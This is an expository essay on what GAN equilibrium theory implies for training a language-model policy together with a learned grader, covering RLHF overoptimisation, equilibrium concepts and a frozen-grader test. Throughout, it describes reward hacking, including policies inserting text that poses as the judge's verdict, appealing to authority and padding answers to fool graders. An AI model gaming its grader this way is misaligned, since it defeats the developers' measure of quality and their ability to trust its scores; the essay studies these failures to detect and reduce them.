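# What the equilibrium theory of generative adversarial networks teaches about training a policy together with its grader

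## GANs and policies trained with a learned grader

A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples of something, such as photographs of faces. The discriminator receives real and generated examples and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart better, and adjusts the generator to produce examples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. GANs turned out to be hard to train. Some runs never converge, and others end with a generator that produces only a handful of different images. Many theoretical papers have studied why.

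Much of the training of large language models now has a similar form. Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, to produce outputs that a grader scores highly. A grader here is any learned model whose score serves as the policy's reward. The score stands in for true quality, which the developers care about but can seldom measure directly. In co-training, the developers update the policy and the grader in turn, each on data that the other has shaped. GAN theory is the most developed account of what happens when two networks train against each other, but how much of it holds for a policy and its grader depends on details in which the two settings differ.

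### The GAN game

The generator $G$ takes a vector of random noise $z$ and turns it into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two networks a single objective, which one network minimises and the other maximises:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

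Here $p_{data}$ is the distribution of real examples and $p_z$ is the distribution of the noise. The first term is high when the discriminator rates real examples as probably real, and the second is high when it rates generated ones as probably fake. The generator never receives a real example. It learns about the real data only through the discriminator's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the rating. In practice, training alternates between some number of gradient steps for the discriminator and one for the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step each because that took the least computation.

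Suppose now that the generator stands still and the discriminator becomes as good as it can be. Write $p_G$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. Each possible $x$ contributes $p_{data}(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the objective. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is largest at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the optimal discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

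If some type of image makes up 3% of the real data and 1% of the generator's output, the optimal discriminator $D^*$ rates it 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives an expression that depends only on the generator, $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{data}$ and $p_G$. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The ideal end point of the game is therefore a generator that reproduces the real distribution exactly and a discriminator that outputs ½ for every input.

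Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, but only if the discriminator attains its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution can move freely. Real networks move by adjusting weights, which the proof does not cover. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) adds that interpreting the game as a distance between distributions requires an extremely flexible discriminator and a vast number of examples, neither of which is available in practice. It shows that a generator can reduce the discriminator to guessing while its distribution is still far from the real one by the usual measures.

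### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

The most familiar learned grader is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a language model's answers to what people prefer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers sample pairs of answers from a starting model and ask annotators which answer in each pair is better. They then fit a reward model $r$ to these comparisons. The fit assumes that annotators prefer answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r(y_1)-r(y_0)})$, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, a lead of one point in score corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

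$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The second part is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the model from which training started, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely give.

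For a fixed grader, the policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and the grader scores one of them a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as often. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$. At that value the optimal policy almost always picks the top-scoring answer, so the limited length of training presumably does more than the penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

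This would do no harm if the reward model were accurate, but it is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and training moves the policy towards outputs unlike those the annotators compared. Wolf and colleagues point out that the reward model then has to score kinds of text it was not trained on. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong, and optimisation favours both. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores without the quality they are meant to measure.

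Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then stalled or fell. In their reinforcement-learning runs, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that the penalty can limit how far a policy moves but does not make moving a given distance safer.

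How far the policy can safely go depends on how much the grader knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked this out for an idealised case in which true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget of $K$ and $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

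where $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. They then ran experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this shape fitted the results closely ($R^2$ between 97% and 99%). So the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. Once the data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The bound does assume that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about their rewards. It therefore leaves open what happens when annotators compare the outputs of a policy that has already learned something, which is the situation in co-training.

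*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, shows what happens to a fixed grader with more recent models. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In their baseline, a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and graded its final answer as correct or incorrect. The reward was the average of eight such grades. The researchers used the right answers only for measurement. On held-out problems, the reward kept rising while accuracy climbed to about 73% and then declined, and the grades agreed less and less with the right answers.

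The policy had learned, among other things, to insert commentary that posed as the judge's own. About 90% of its outputs did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that a policy learned to hack the judge in every set-up in which they trained it directly on the judge's reward. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Their evidence is limited for such a general claim, since it comes from mathematics problems and one family of models, but the claim fits the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

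### Three kinds of co-training

If a fixed grader becomes less reliable as the policy is optimised against it, the obvious response is to keep updating the grader. Developers do this in at least three ways, which differ in where the grader's training signal comes from.

The method closest to a GAN trains the policy using a discriminator and a set of demonstrations. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method at Microsoft to transfer the abilities of a large "teacher" model, GPT-5-Chat, to smaller "students" using only the teacher's text. The student is the policy. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt higher than the student's answer to the same prompt, and its score for the student's answer is the student's reward. The researchers also tried training the discriminator in advance and freezing it.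 After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the frozen discriminator, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps.

What such a discriminator measures follows from the same mathematics as in a GAN. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Meta, derived the best possible score:

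$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This is another form of the GAN formula, since $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equals $p_{data}/p_G$. Ma and colleagues give the example of a teacher that answers in manner A 80% of the time and in manner B 20% of the time, and a student that does the reverse. The best discriminator then scores A above B by $\log 16$, or about 2.77. Once the student matches the teacher, the gap is zero. The score therefore reflects an answer's quality only to the extent that the teacher currently gives good answers more often than the student does.

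Human writing can take the teacher's place. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to tell human-written outputs from the policy's. They rewarded the policy with the discriminator's probability that an output was human-written, multiplied by a pass-or-fail check of correctness. On a program-repair task, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the repairs stayed about as small as human ones. A policy trained on the pass-or-fail check alone tended to rewrite the programs from scratch.

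A label-trained grader learns from outside judgements of the policy's own outputs, so refitting it means collecting new labels as the policy changes. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies weekly with fresh human feedback (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Wolf and colleagues studied this loop on a small scale, using a larger reward model instead of human annotators to supply the preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's outputs, refitted the grader and trained the policy again. Reward hacking tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every setup they tried.

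The third way is to train a verifier against a prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with yes-or-no questions. The prover sends the verifier a message. The verifier's loss is low when it answers correctly, and the prover's loss is low when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there and answer "yes" only if it found the sign. Anil and colleagues wanted a verifier that some prover can always convince when the answer is "yes" (completeness) and that no prover can trick when the answer is "no" (soundness). *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies the idea to language models. In each round of training, "translator"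 models learn to turn a solver's solutions into text that the verifier scores well, and then the verifier learns from the translators' outputs.

### Equilibrium concepts

To ask where any of these processes might come to rest, one needs some vocabulary from game theory.

A player's best response is the optimal choice given the other player's choice. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock. In a GAN, $D^*$ is the discriminator's best response to the generator. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observed in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the sample that the discriminator rates highest, which is one cause of mode collapse.

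A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are at a Nash equilibrium if both keep left, and at another if both keep right. The ideal end point of a GAN is also a Nash equilibrium. When the generator's distribution matches the data distribution, no discriminator does better than one that outputs ½ everywhere, and the generator can't improve its result against that discriminator by changing.

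A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first, foreseeing that the other, the follower, will best-respond. Take a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses Left and the row player gets 2. If the row player can commit to Down first, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 3. Committing first can therefore change the outcome, and developers partly control which model commits first in a training run.

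A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and a mixed strategy is a random draw among several. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to an opponent who notices, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with even odds. For neural networks, a pure strategy is one set of weights, even if the network is a generator or language model that produces random outputs. A mixed strategy would be a random draw among several complete networks. Arora and colleagues studied such mixtures because a GAN may not have a pure equilibrium.

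### Five differences

A GAN's target, the distribution of real images, stays fixed during training, and the game has a natural end when the generator's distribution matches it. Distillation from a teacher also has a fixed target distribution, as does the discriminator's part of the reward in Damani and colleagues' method. A grader trained on labels scores outputs but gives the policy no distribution to match. Its scores don't determine how often the policy should give each of several equally good answers. If training includes a KL penalty, the reference model determines those frequencies.

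In the GAN objective, one network's gain is exactly the other's loss, although Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a slightly different generator objective in practice, which gives stronger gradients early in training and has the same end point. A policy and a grader trained on labels are not strictly opposed, because the grader's loss does not favour low scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) models this loss as the squared error between the grader's score and the true utility, averaged over the current policy's outputs, plus a regularisation term. A policy that gives excellent answers and gets accurate, high scores for them can satisfy both objectives. A prover and verifier fall in between, because their objectives agree when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

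A GAN's generator produces samples but doesn't give the probability of any particular image. A language-model policy assigns a probability to every possible output, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (word fragments) in that output. The KL penalty relies on these probabilities. In the distillation experiments, the researchers had only samples from the teacher, not its probabilities.

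The grader's feedback also reaches the policy differently. An image generator receives gradients through the discriminator. Sampling discrete text tokens is not differentiable, so Chi and colleagues give the student the discriminator's score as a single number per answer. Ma and colleagues do the same with eight answers to each prompt. They subtract the group's average from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation, and the student becomes more likely to give the answers whose results are above zero. The student therefore learns that one whole answer scored higher than another, but not which words made the difference.

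The last difference is that a verifier is still needed after training, whereas a GAN's users keep the generator and no longer need the discriminator. Chi and colleagues' algorithm likewise returns only the student. People will rely on a verifier to check answers, including answers from provers it was not trained with. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze their verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to convince it. The verifier remained robust on their two algorithmic tasks.

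## Checking whether a stable policy–grader pair can exist

Before co-training a policy and a grader, developers can ask whether any policy–grader pair forms a Nash equilibrium, where training could settle. If no such pair exists, training may still stay near one point, but only while both models keep learning. Once the developers stop updating the grader, the policy can raise its score by moving away from that point. GAN theorists have studied this question closely, and part of their answer also applies to policies and graders.

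### Games without a stable pair

An equilibrium may not exist even for a function of two variables. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives the example $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where one player picks $x$ to minimise $f$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. Only the sum matters, so whoever moves last gets their preferred result. At a peak of the sine, the minimiser gains by shifting $x$, at a trough the maximiser gains by shifting $y$, and on a slope both gain by moving. So no pair $(x,y)$ is stable, even if the players can take only small steps.

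The same game has a solution if the minimiser moves first. The maximiser's best reply brings $f$ to 1 whatever $x$ the minimiser chooses, so every $x$ is equally good, and any $x$ paired with a best reply is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Jin and colleagues call such a pair a global minimax point. They show that one always exists if $f$ is continuous and both players choose from compact (closed and bounded) sets, such as network weights confined to a fixed range. The minimiser's worst-case loss, $\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$, is then continuous on a compact set, so it has a minimum.

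This guarantee has limited practical value because finding the point is computationally intractable in general, and gradient training may not stay there. For example, $f=0.2xy-\cos y$ has a global minimax point at $(0,\pi)$, but the slope in $x$ there is about 0.63, so gradient descent would immediately move away from it.

Another of their examples shows how one point can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. Take $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$ at the origin. With $y$ fixed at 0, the function is just $-x^2$, and the minimiser gains by leaving: moving to $x=1$ lowers $f$ from 0 to −1. But the maximiser's best reply to $x$ is $y=5x/2$, and substituting it gives

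$$-x^2+12.5x^2-6.25x^2=5.25x^2$$

Once the maximiser replies to $x=1$, the objective is 5.25 instead of −1, so a minimiser that foresees the reply stays at zero. The origin is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that real GAN objectives can lack a Nash equilibrium. Their simplest case is a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator can give a sample any number as its score, but the scores of two samples can't differ by more than the distance between the samples. The objective is the average score of real samples minus the average score of generated ones. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, written $N(0,4)$. The generator outputs $wz+u$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and the scale $w$ may not exceed 1, so it can shift its output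 anywhere but can't spread it as widely as the data.

The generator's best choice is $w=1$ and $u=0$. Samples far from zero are then more likely to be real, and the optimal discriminator is $D(x)=|x|$. The average of $|x|$ is about 1.60 for the data and 0.80 for the generator's samples, and the objective is their difference, about 0.80.

With this discriminator held fixed, the generator can raise its score by shifting its mean, because samples farther from zero in either direction score higher. At $u=3$ its average score is about 3.00 and the objective falls to 1.60 − 3.00, or about −1.4, even though its samples look less like the data than before. If the discriminator adapts again, the objective rises to about 3.0, nearly four times its starting value. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that this happens for every generator in this setting. There is always an optimal discriminator that is bowl-shaped,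 so the generator can always gain by moving its samples up one side of the bowl. They prove corresponding results for the original GAN and several of its variants, again with linear generators of limited scale.

As in the original GAN, an equilibrium exists if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. One can also exist when it can't. For example, if the data have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the generator's scale must be at least 1, its output is always too spread out. The optimal discriminator is then $-|x|$, which gives higher scores to samples nearer the centre, and the generator can't improve its score because its scale is already at the minimum. Problems arise when the score rewards something the generator can produce without limit as a substitute for something it can't produce.

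In language models, length is an obvious candidate. A small student may be unable to match its teacher's thoroughness, but it can easily write as much or more. The overlong answers that Chi and colleagues saw when they froze the discriminator look like the same effect, although they did not test for this mechanism.

### Mixtures and limited replies

Arora and colleagues proposed to restore the equilibrium by letting the players use mixed strategies. In one of their examples, the real data lie at three equally spaced points on a circle. The generator can produce only one point, and the discriminator gives high scores around one angle of its choice. The discriminator's best response is always to move to a real point away from the generator, and the generator's best response is then to move there too. A mixture of three generators, one at each real point, stops this cycle because it reproduces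 the data, so the discriminator can no longer distinguish real from generated points.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in a game like this if both players can randomise. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why randomising helps when the players are neural networks. The payoff may depend very irregularly on the weights, but the expected payoff is an average of payoffs, so it is linear in the probabilities. But each player must then choose a probability distribution over all possible settings of its weights, which no computer can represent exactly.

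Arora and colleagues show that, against a discriminator with $p$ parameters, a finite mixture of roughly $(p/\epsilon^2)\log(p/\epsilon)$ generators can reach an equilibrium in which neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$. The result assumes that a generator can approximate any single sample arbitrarily closely. They also combine the mixture into one larger network, which uses part of its random input to select one sub-generator and suppress the others. This turns the mixed strategy into a pure one, but the network needs about $p^2$ parameters. If $p$ is a million, that is around a trillion parameters, before including the logarithmic and $1/\epsilon^2$ factors.

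The experiments used a mixture of five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the mixture raised the Inception Score (an automatic measure of image quality and variety) from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair with about as many parameters as the mixture reached 7.34, so size accounts for only part of the gain. We can't tell from the scores whether the mixture was near an equilibrium.

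Farnia and Ozdaglar instead keep single networks and change what counts as stable. They allow the discriminator a limited reply before asking whether the generator has gained anything. In place of the objective $V(G,D)$ they use

$$V_\lambda^{prox}(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\ V(G,\tilde D)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D-D\|^2$$

where the last term charges the discriminator for moving from $D$ to $\tilde D$. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new objective. As $\lambda$ grows, replying becomes so expensive that the discriminator stays put, and the definition approaches the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At $\lambda=0$ the reply costs nothing and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

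The function $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ shows what happens in between. Starting from $y=0$, its proximal objective works out to

$$\left(\frac{25}{4+2\lambda}-1\right)x^2$$

When $\lambda$ is below 10.5, the bracket is positive and the origin is stable. Above 10.5, the permitted reply is too small to offset the gain from leaving the origin. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the generator closest to the data gives a proximal equilibrium for suitable values of $\lambda$, under some technical conditions on the optimal discriminators.

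In co-training, a larger $\lambda$ corresponds loosely to a grader that can learn less between policy updates. A pair that is stable when the grader updates often may be unstable when it updates rarely, so developers who cut back on grader updates to save money on labels can't assume that earlier signs of stability still hold.

### Two exploits and one guard

A policy and a grader can face the same difficulty in a very small game. Suppose two exploits fool an untrained grader. Exploit A is text that imitates a judge's verdict, and exploit B is an appeal to authority. The grader has enough capacity or labels to learn to guard against only one of them. The policy earns 1 if its exploit fools the grader and 0 if it doesn't, and the grader's loss equals the policy's gain.

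| | Grader guards A | Grader guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy uses A | 0 | 1 |
| Policy uses B | 1 | 0 |

This is matching pennies again. No pure pair is stable. At the only equilibrium, both players randomise at even odds, so half of all exploit attempts succeed. If there are $n$ equally useful exploits and the grader can guard against $k$ of them, the share of attempts that succeed at equilibrium is $1-k/n$. Reward hacking may therefore still be common even if a run reaches an equilibrium.

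Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion from different premises. They assume, among other things, that quality has many dimensions, evaluation is finite and an agent has limited resources. They prove that an optimised agent will then put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method. In their account too, reaching the equilibrium doesn't remove the hacking, because the hacking is part of the equilibrium.

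Whether the policy hacks also depends on how well an honest answer scores. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 whichever exploit the grader guards against. If the grader guards only against A, exploit B still scores 1, so the policy hacks. If the grader guards against A or B at random with equal probability, each exploit scores 0.5 on average, so the honest answer becomes the best choice. If the honest answer scored 0.4, the policy would go back to hacking. The policy will therefore hack the same grader more often on hard problems, where its honest attempts seldom succeed, than on easy ones.

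With a KL penalty and no honest answer available, this game can have a stable pure pair if the reference model strongly prefers one exploit, but not if it uses both equally often. In the equal case, if the grader guards A and $\beta=1$, the policy uses B 73% of the time, so the grader should switch to guarding B. The same happens for any $\beta$. If the reference model instead uses A nine times as often as B, then with $\beta=1$ the policy uses B only about 23% of the time, even though A no longer works. The grader does best to keep guarding A, so the pair is stable. This holds for any $\beta$ above about 0.46. B still gets past the grader every time the policy uses it, so this stable pair also involves hacking.

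### Randomising over outputs and averaging graders

Policies have an advantage over the players in Arora and colleagues' theory, because a language model already randomises over its outputs. One set of weights can produce exploit A half the time and exploit B the other half, which is a pure strategy in weights but a mixed strategy in outputs. A language model also does not need the selector that Arora and colleagues built into their larger generator, because the first few sampled tokens can make the selection and the rest of the answer depends on them.

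A grader normally gives a fixed score to a given output, but developers can get the effect of choosing randomly between graders by averaging their scores. The policy's expected reward is linear in the score, so the average of two graders' scores gives each output the same expected reward as picking one of the two graders at random. In the game where an honest answer is worth 0.6, averaging a grader that guards against exploit A with one that guards against exploit B makes each exploit worth 0.5, so the policy gets the highest reward by answering honestly.

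A reward is simpler than a GAN objective in this respect. Arora and colleagues note that a mixture of discriminators is more complicated than a mixture of generators, because the objective may be nonlinear in the discriminator's output. The equivalence for policies is also only approximate if the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, as Ma and colleagues' algorithm does.

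Averaging helps only if the graders have different weaknesses. The eight grades that Kenton and colleagues averaged all came from the same frozen model, so averaging them reduces noise but leaves any flaw they share. Graders that started from different base models, or learned from different labels, are more likely to have different weaknesses.

### When an equilibrium must exist

An equilibrium is certain to exist in one setting, where the policy can be any probability distribution over a finite set of outputs and the grader can be any function that gives each output a score between two fixed limits. The set of possible policies and the set of possible graders are then both compact and convex (a set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members). The remaining conditions concern the objectives.

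In the policy's objective, the expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex in them. The objective is therefore concave, which means that a mixture of two policies does at least as well as the average of their separate results. The usual grader losses, such as squared error, the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons and the logistic loss for discriminators, are convex in the grader's scores.

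So each player's best responses to a given opponent form a non-empty convex set. Since the objectives are also continuous, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one policy and one grader that are best responses to each other. The grader doesn't need to randomise over score functions. Because its loss is convex, the average of several score functions has a loss no higher than the expected loss of picking one of them at random.

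The two-exploit game had no stable pair because its grader had only two options, which included neither their average nor a grader that guards against both exploits. A neural network of fixed size has a similar limitation. If two settings of its weights give two score functions, usually no third setting gives exactly their average, and the loss is not convex in the weights, so the guarantee of an equilibrium no longer applies. An equilibrium may still exist, and a larger network makes that more plausible because it can come closer to any given average.

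Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied this kind of argument to a working system. A process reward model is a grader that judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In their game, a generator takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and rewrites it. The generator earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the grader accepts it, 0 if the grader catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The grader earns 1 for a right judgement and loses 1 for a wrong one. A rule-based comparison with the reference solution determines which steps are correct.

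Juneja and colleagues use Glicksberg's generalisation of Nash's theorem to prove that the game between policy and grader has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even though the two payoffs don't sum to zero as they do in a GAN. They add in a footnote that the proof concerns probability distributions over actions. It doesn't imply that any single set of weights achieves the equilibrium or that gradient training will find it, which is a separate problem involving cycling.

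Some games have exactly one equilibrium. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker model produces prompts and a defender model answers them, and each may choose any distribution over its outputs. The defender has a single best way to answer each prompt, whichever prompts the attacker favours. Given that defender, the attacker also has a single best strategy. This reasoning doesn't extend to a policy and a label-trained grader, because the grader's loss depends on which outputs the policy produces. They can have several equilibria, some of them bad.

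### Mistakes that no label corrects

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A has a true quality of 1, and the grader scores it 1. Answer B has a true quality of 2, but the grader scores it 0. Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives A, so all new labels are for A, which the grader already scores correctly. The policy can't raise its score by switching to B, and the grader can't reduce its loss on the policy's outputs because that loss is already zero. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the policy never switches to the better answer. Game theorists call this kind of outcome self-confirming, because play never produces the evidence that would correct the mistaken belief.

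When the grader overrates an answer, the mistake tends to correct itself, because the policy moves towards that answer, annotators see many examples of it, and the next version of the grader gives it a lower score. Repeated labelling is therefore much better at finding outputs that score too high than ones that score too low. Even after hacking has faded and the scores match the labels, the grader may still undervalue better answers.

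A KL penalty helps in principle, because it makes the policy at least occasionally give every answer that the reference model might give. How often the policy gives each answer depends on $\beta$. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and $\beta=1$, B remains common enough for labelling to reveal the mistake soon. With $\beta=0.1$, B is so rare that a batch of 10,000 labels will more likely than not contain no example of it. At the far lower value that Wolf and colleagues used, a fully optimised policy would in practice never give B.

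GANs are much less exposed to this problem. The discriminator is trained on real examples at every update, whatever the generator produces. If the generator never makes some kind of real image, the optimal discriminator gives that kind the highest possible rating. A policy trained against a discriminator and a set of demonstrations has the same protection, but only for what the demonstrations contain. The discriminator will give a low score to an answer that is better than any of them, because the teacher never writes such answers.

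A self-confirming mistake could easily arise in the game of Juneja and colleagues. The generator loses a point for every correct step, so a successful generator produces almost only wrong ones. A grader trained only on that generator's steps could reject every step and nearly always be right. Half of the grader's training examples are correct steps from reference solutions. The other half are errors from current and past versions of the generator, so that the grader can still catch the older errors.

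Developers can check whether the grader underrates some outputs by labelling ones the current policy rarely produces. These can come from the reference model, people or earlier checkpoints. If annotators consistently rate some of them well above the grader's scores, the policy has probably converged to the wrong behaviour. Labels on the policy's own outputs could not have revealed this, however many the developers collected.

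### Freezing the grader

We can't determine from theory whether a particular pair of networks is at an equilibrium, but we can test it approximately by freezing one network and checking whether the other improves with further training.

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether three widely used kinds of GAN had reached an equilibrium after training. They trained each kind on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrities' faces), for a total of six runs. After 200,000 generator updates in each run, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the pair had been at an equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have fallen. In all six runs it fell rapidly from the beginning, and the images lost their quality completely.

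Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, obtained the same result on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the data. They also found that, around the point where training stopped, the objective curved upwards along some directions in the generator's weights and downwards along others. The generator is trained to minimise the objective, so at a local equilibrium the objective could not curve downwards along any of these directions. The stopping point was therefore not a good local solution that the generator left only because it took large steps.

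These GANs had nevertheless been producing good images. To find out what kept them stable, Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the test with the proximal objective. For each generator update, they trained a copy of the frozen discriminator for 50 steps in response, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Image quality and the objective now changed little in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the objective still fell, but only about a third as much as before. So the generator's stability depended on the discriminator being updated in response.

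Training on the proximal objective from the start also raised the Inception Score in all four CIFAR-10 comparisons, for example from 5.62 to 6.12.

The frozen-grader test applies the same idea to a policy. The developers stop updating the grader, keep training the policy with the same KL penalty, and track the true quality of its outputs with fresh human labels or known right answers. If the score and true quality both rise, the policy had more to learn and the grader is still a good guide. If the score rises while true quality falls, the policy has begun to hack the grader. If the policy's full objective, including the penalty, stops improving, either the policy is at or near a local best response or the optimiser is stuck.

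The two-exploit game with an honest answer worth 0.6 shows what the test can detect. If we freeze a grader that currently guards against A, the policy moves to B, where every attempt succeeds. The policy stays with the honest answer if we instead freeze the average of the two graders. The two set-ups might have looked much alike during co-training, since a single grader that keeps switching between guarding against A and B can also hold the success rate of exploits to about half.

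Sidheekh and colleagues turn this idea into a measure for GANs. The ordinary duality gap is the objective with the best discriminator against the current generator, minus the objective with the best generator against the current discriminator. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In the example with data from $N(0,4)$, however, the gap is infinite even for the best possible generator, because the generator can increase $|x|$ without limit. Their proximal version lets the discriminator make its limited reply, and it is zero at any proximal equilibrium. With a label-trained grader, the two objectives are not opposites, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Developers can still train the policy against a frozen grader for a fixed number of steps and record the changes in its score and true quality.

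How much a failed check matters depends on whether the developers intend to keep the grader. If they plan to discard it, as GAN users discard the discriminator, a failure does little harm because they can stop at the checkpoint with the best true quality.

Failing the test matters more if the grader will be used again, either as the reward for the next policy or to pick the best of many candidate answers, because both uses optimise against fixed weights. A grader that failed did well during co-training because it was continually updated, and it will now lack those updates. Its owners can keep updating it or limit how hard anything optimises against it. They could set the limit at the KL divergence where true quality began to fall in the test. Another policy may find other flaws sooner, so the test is worth repeating from several starting models.

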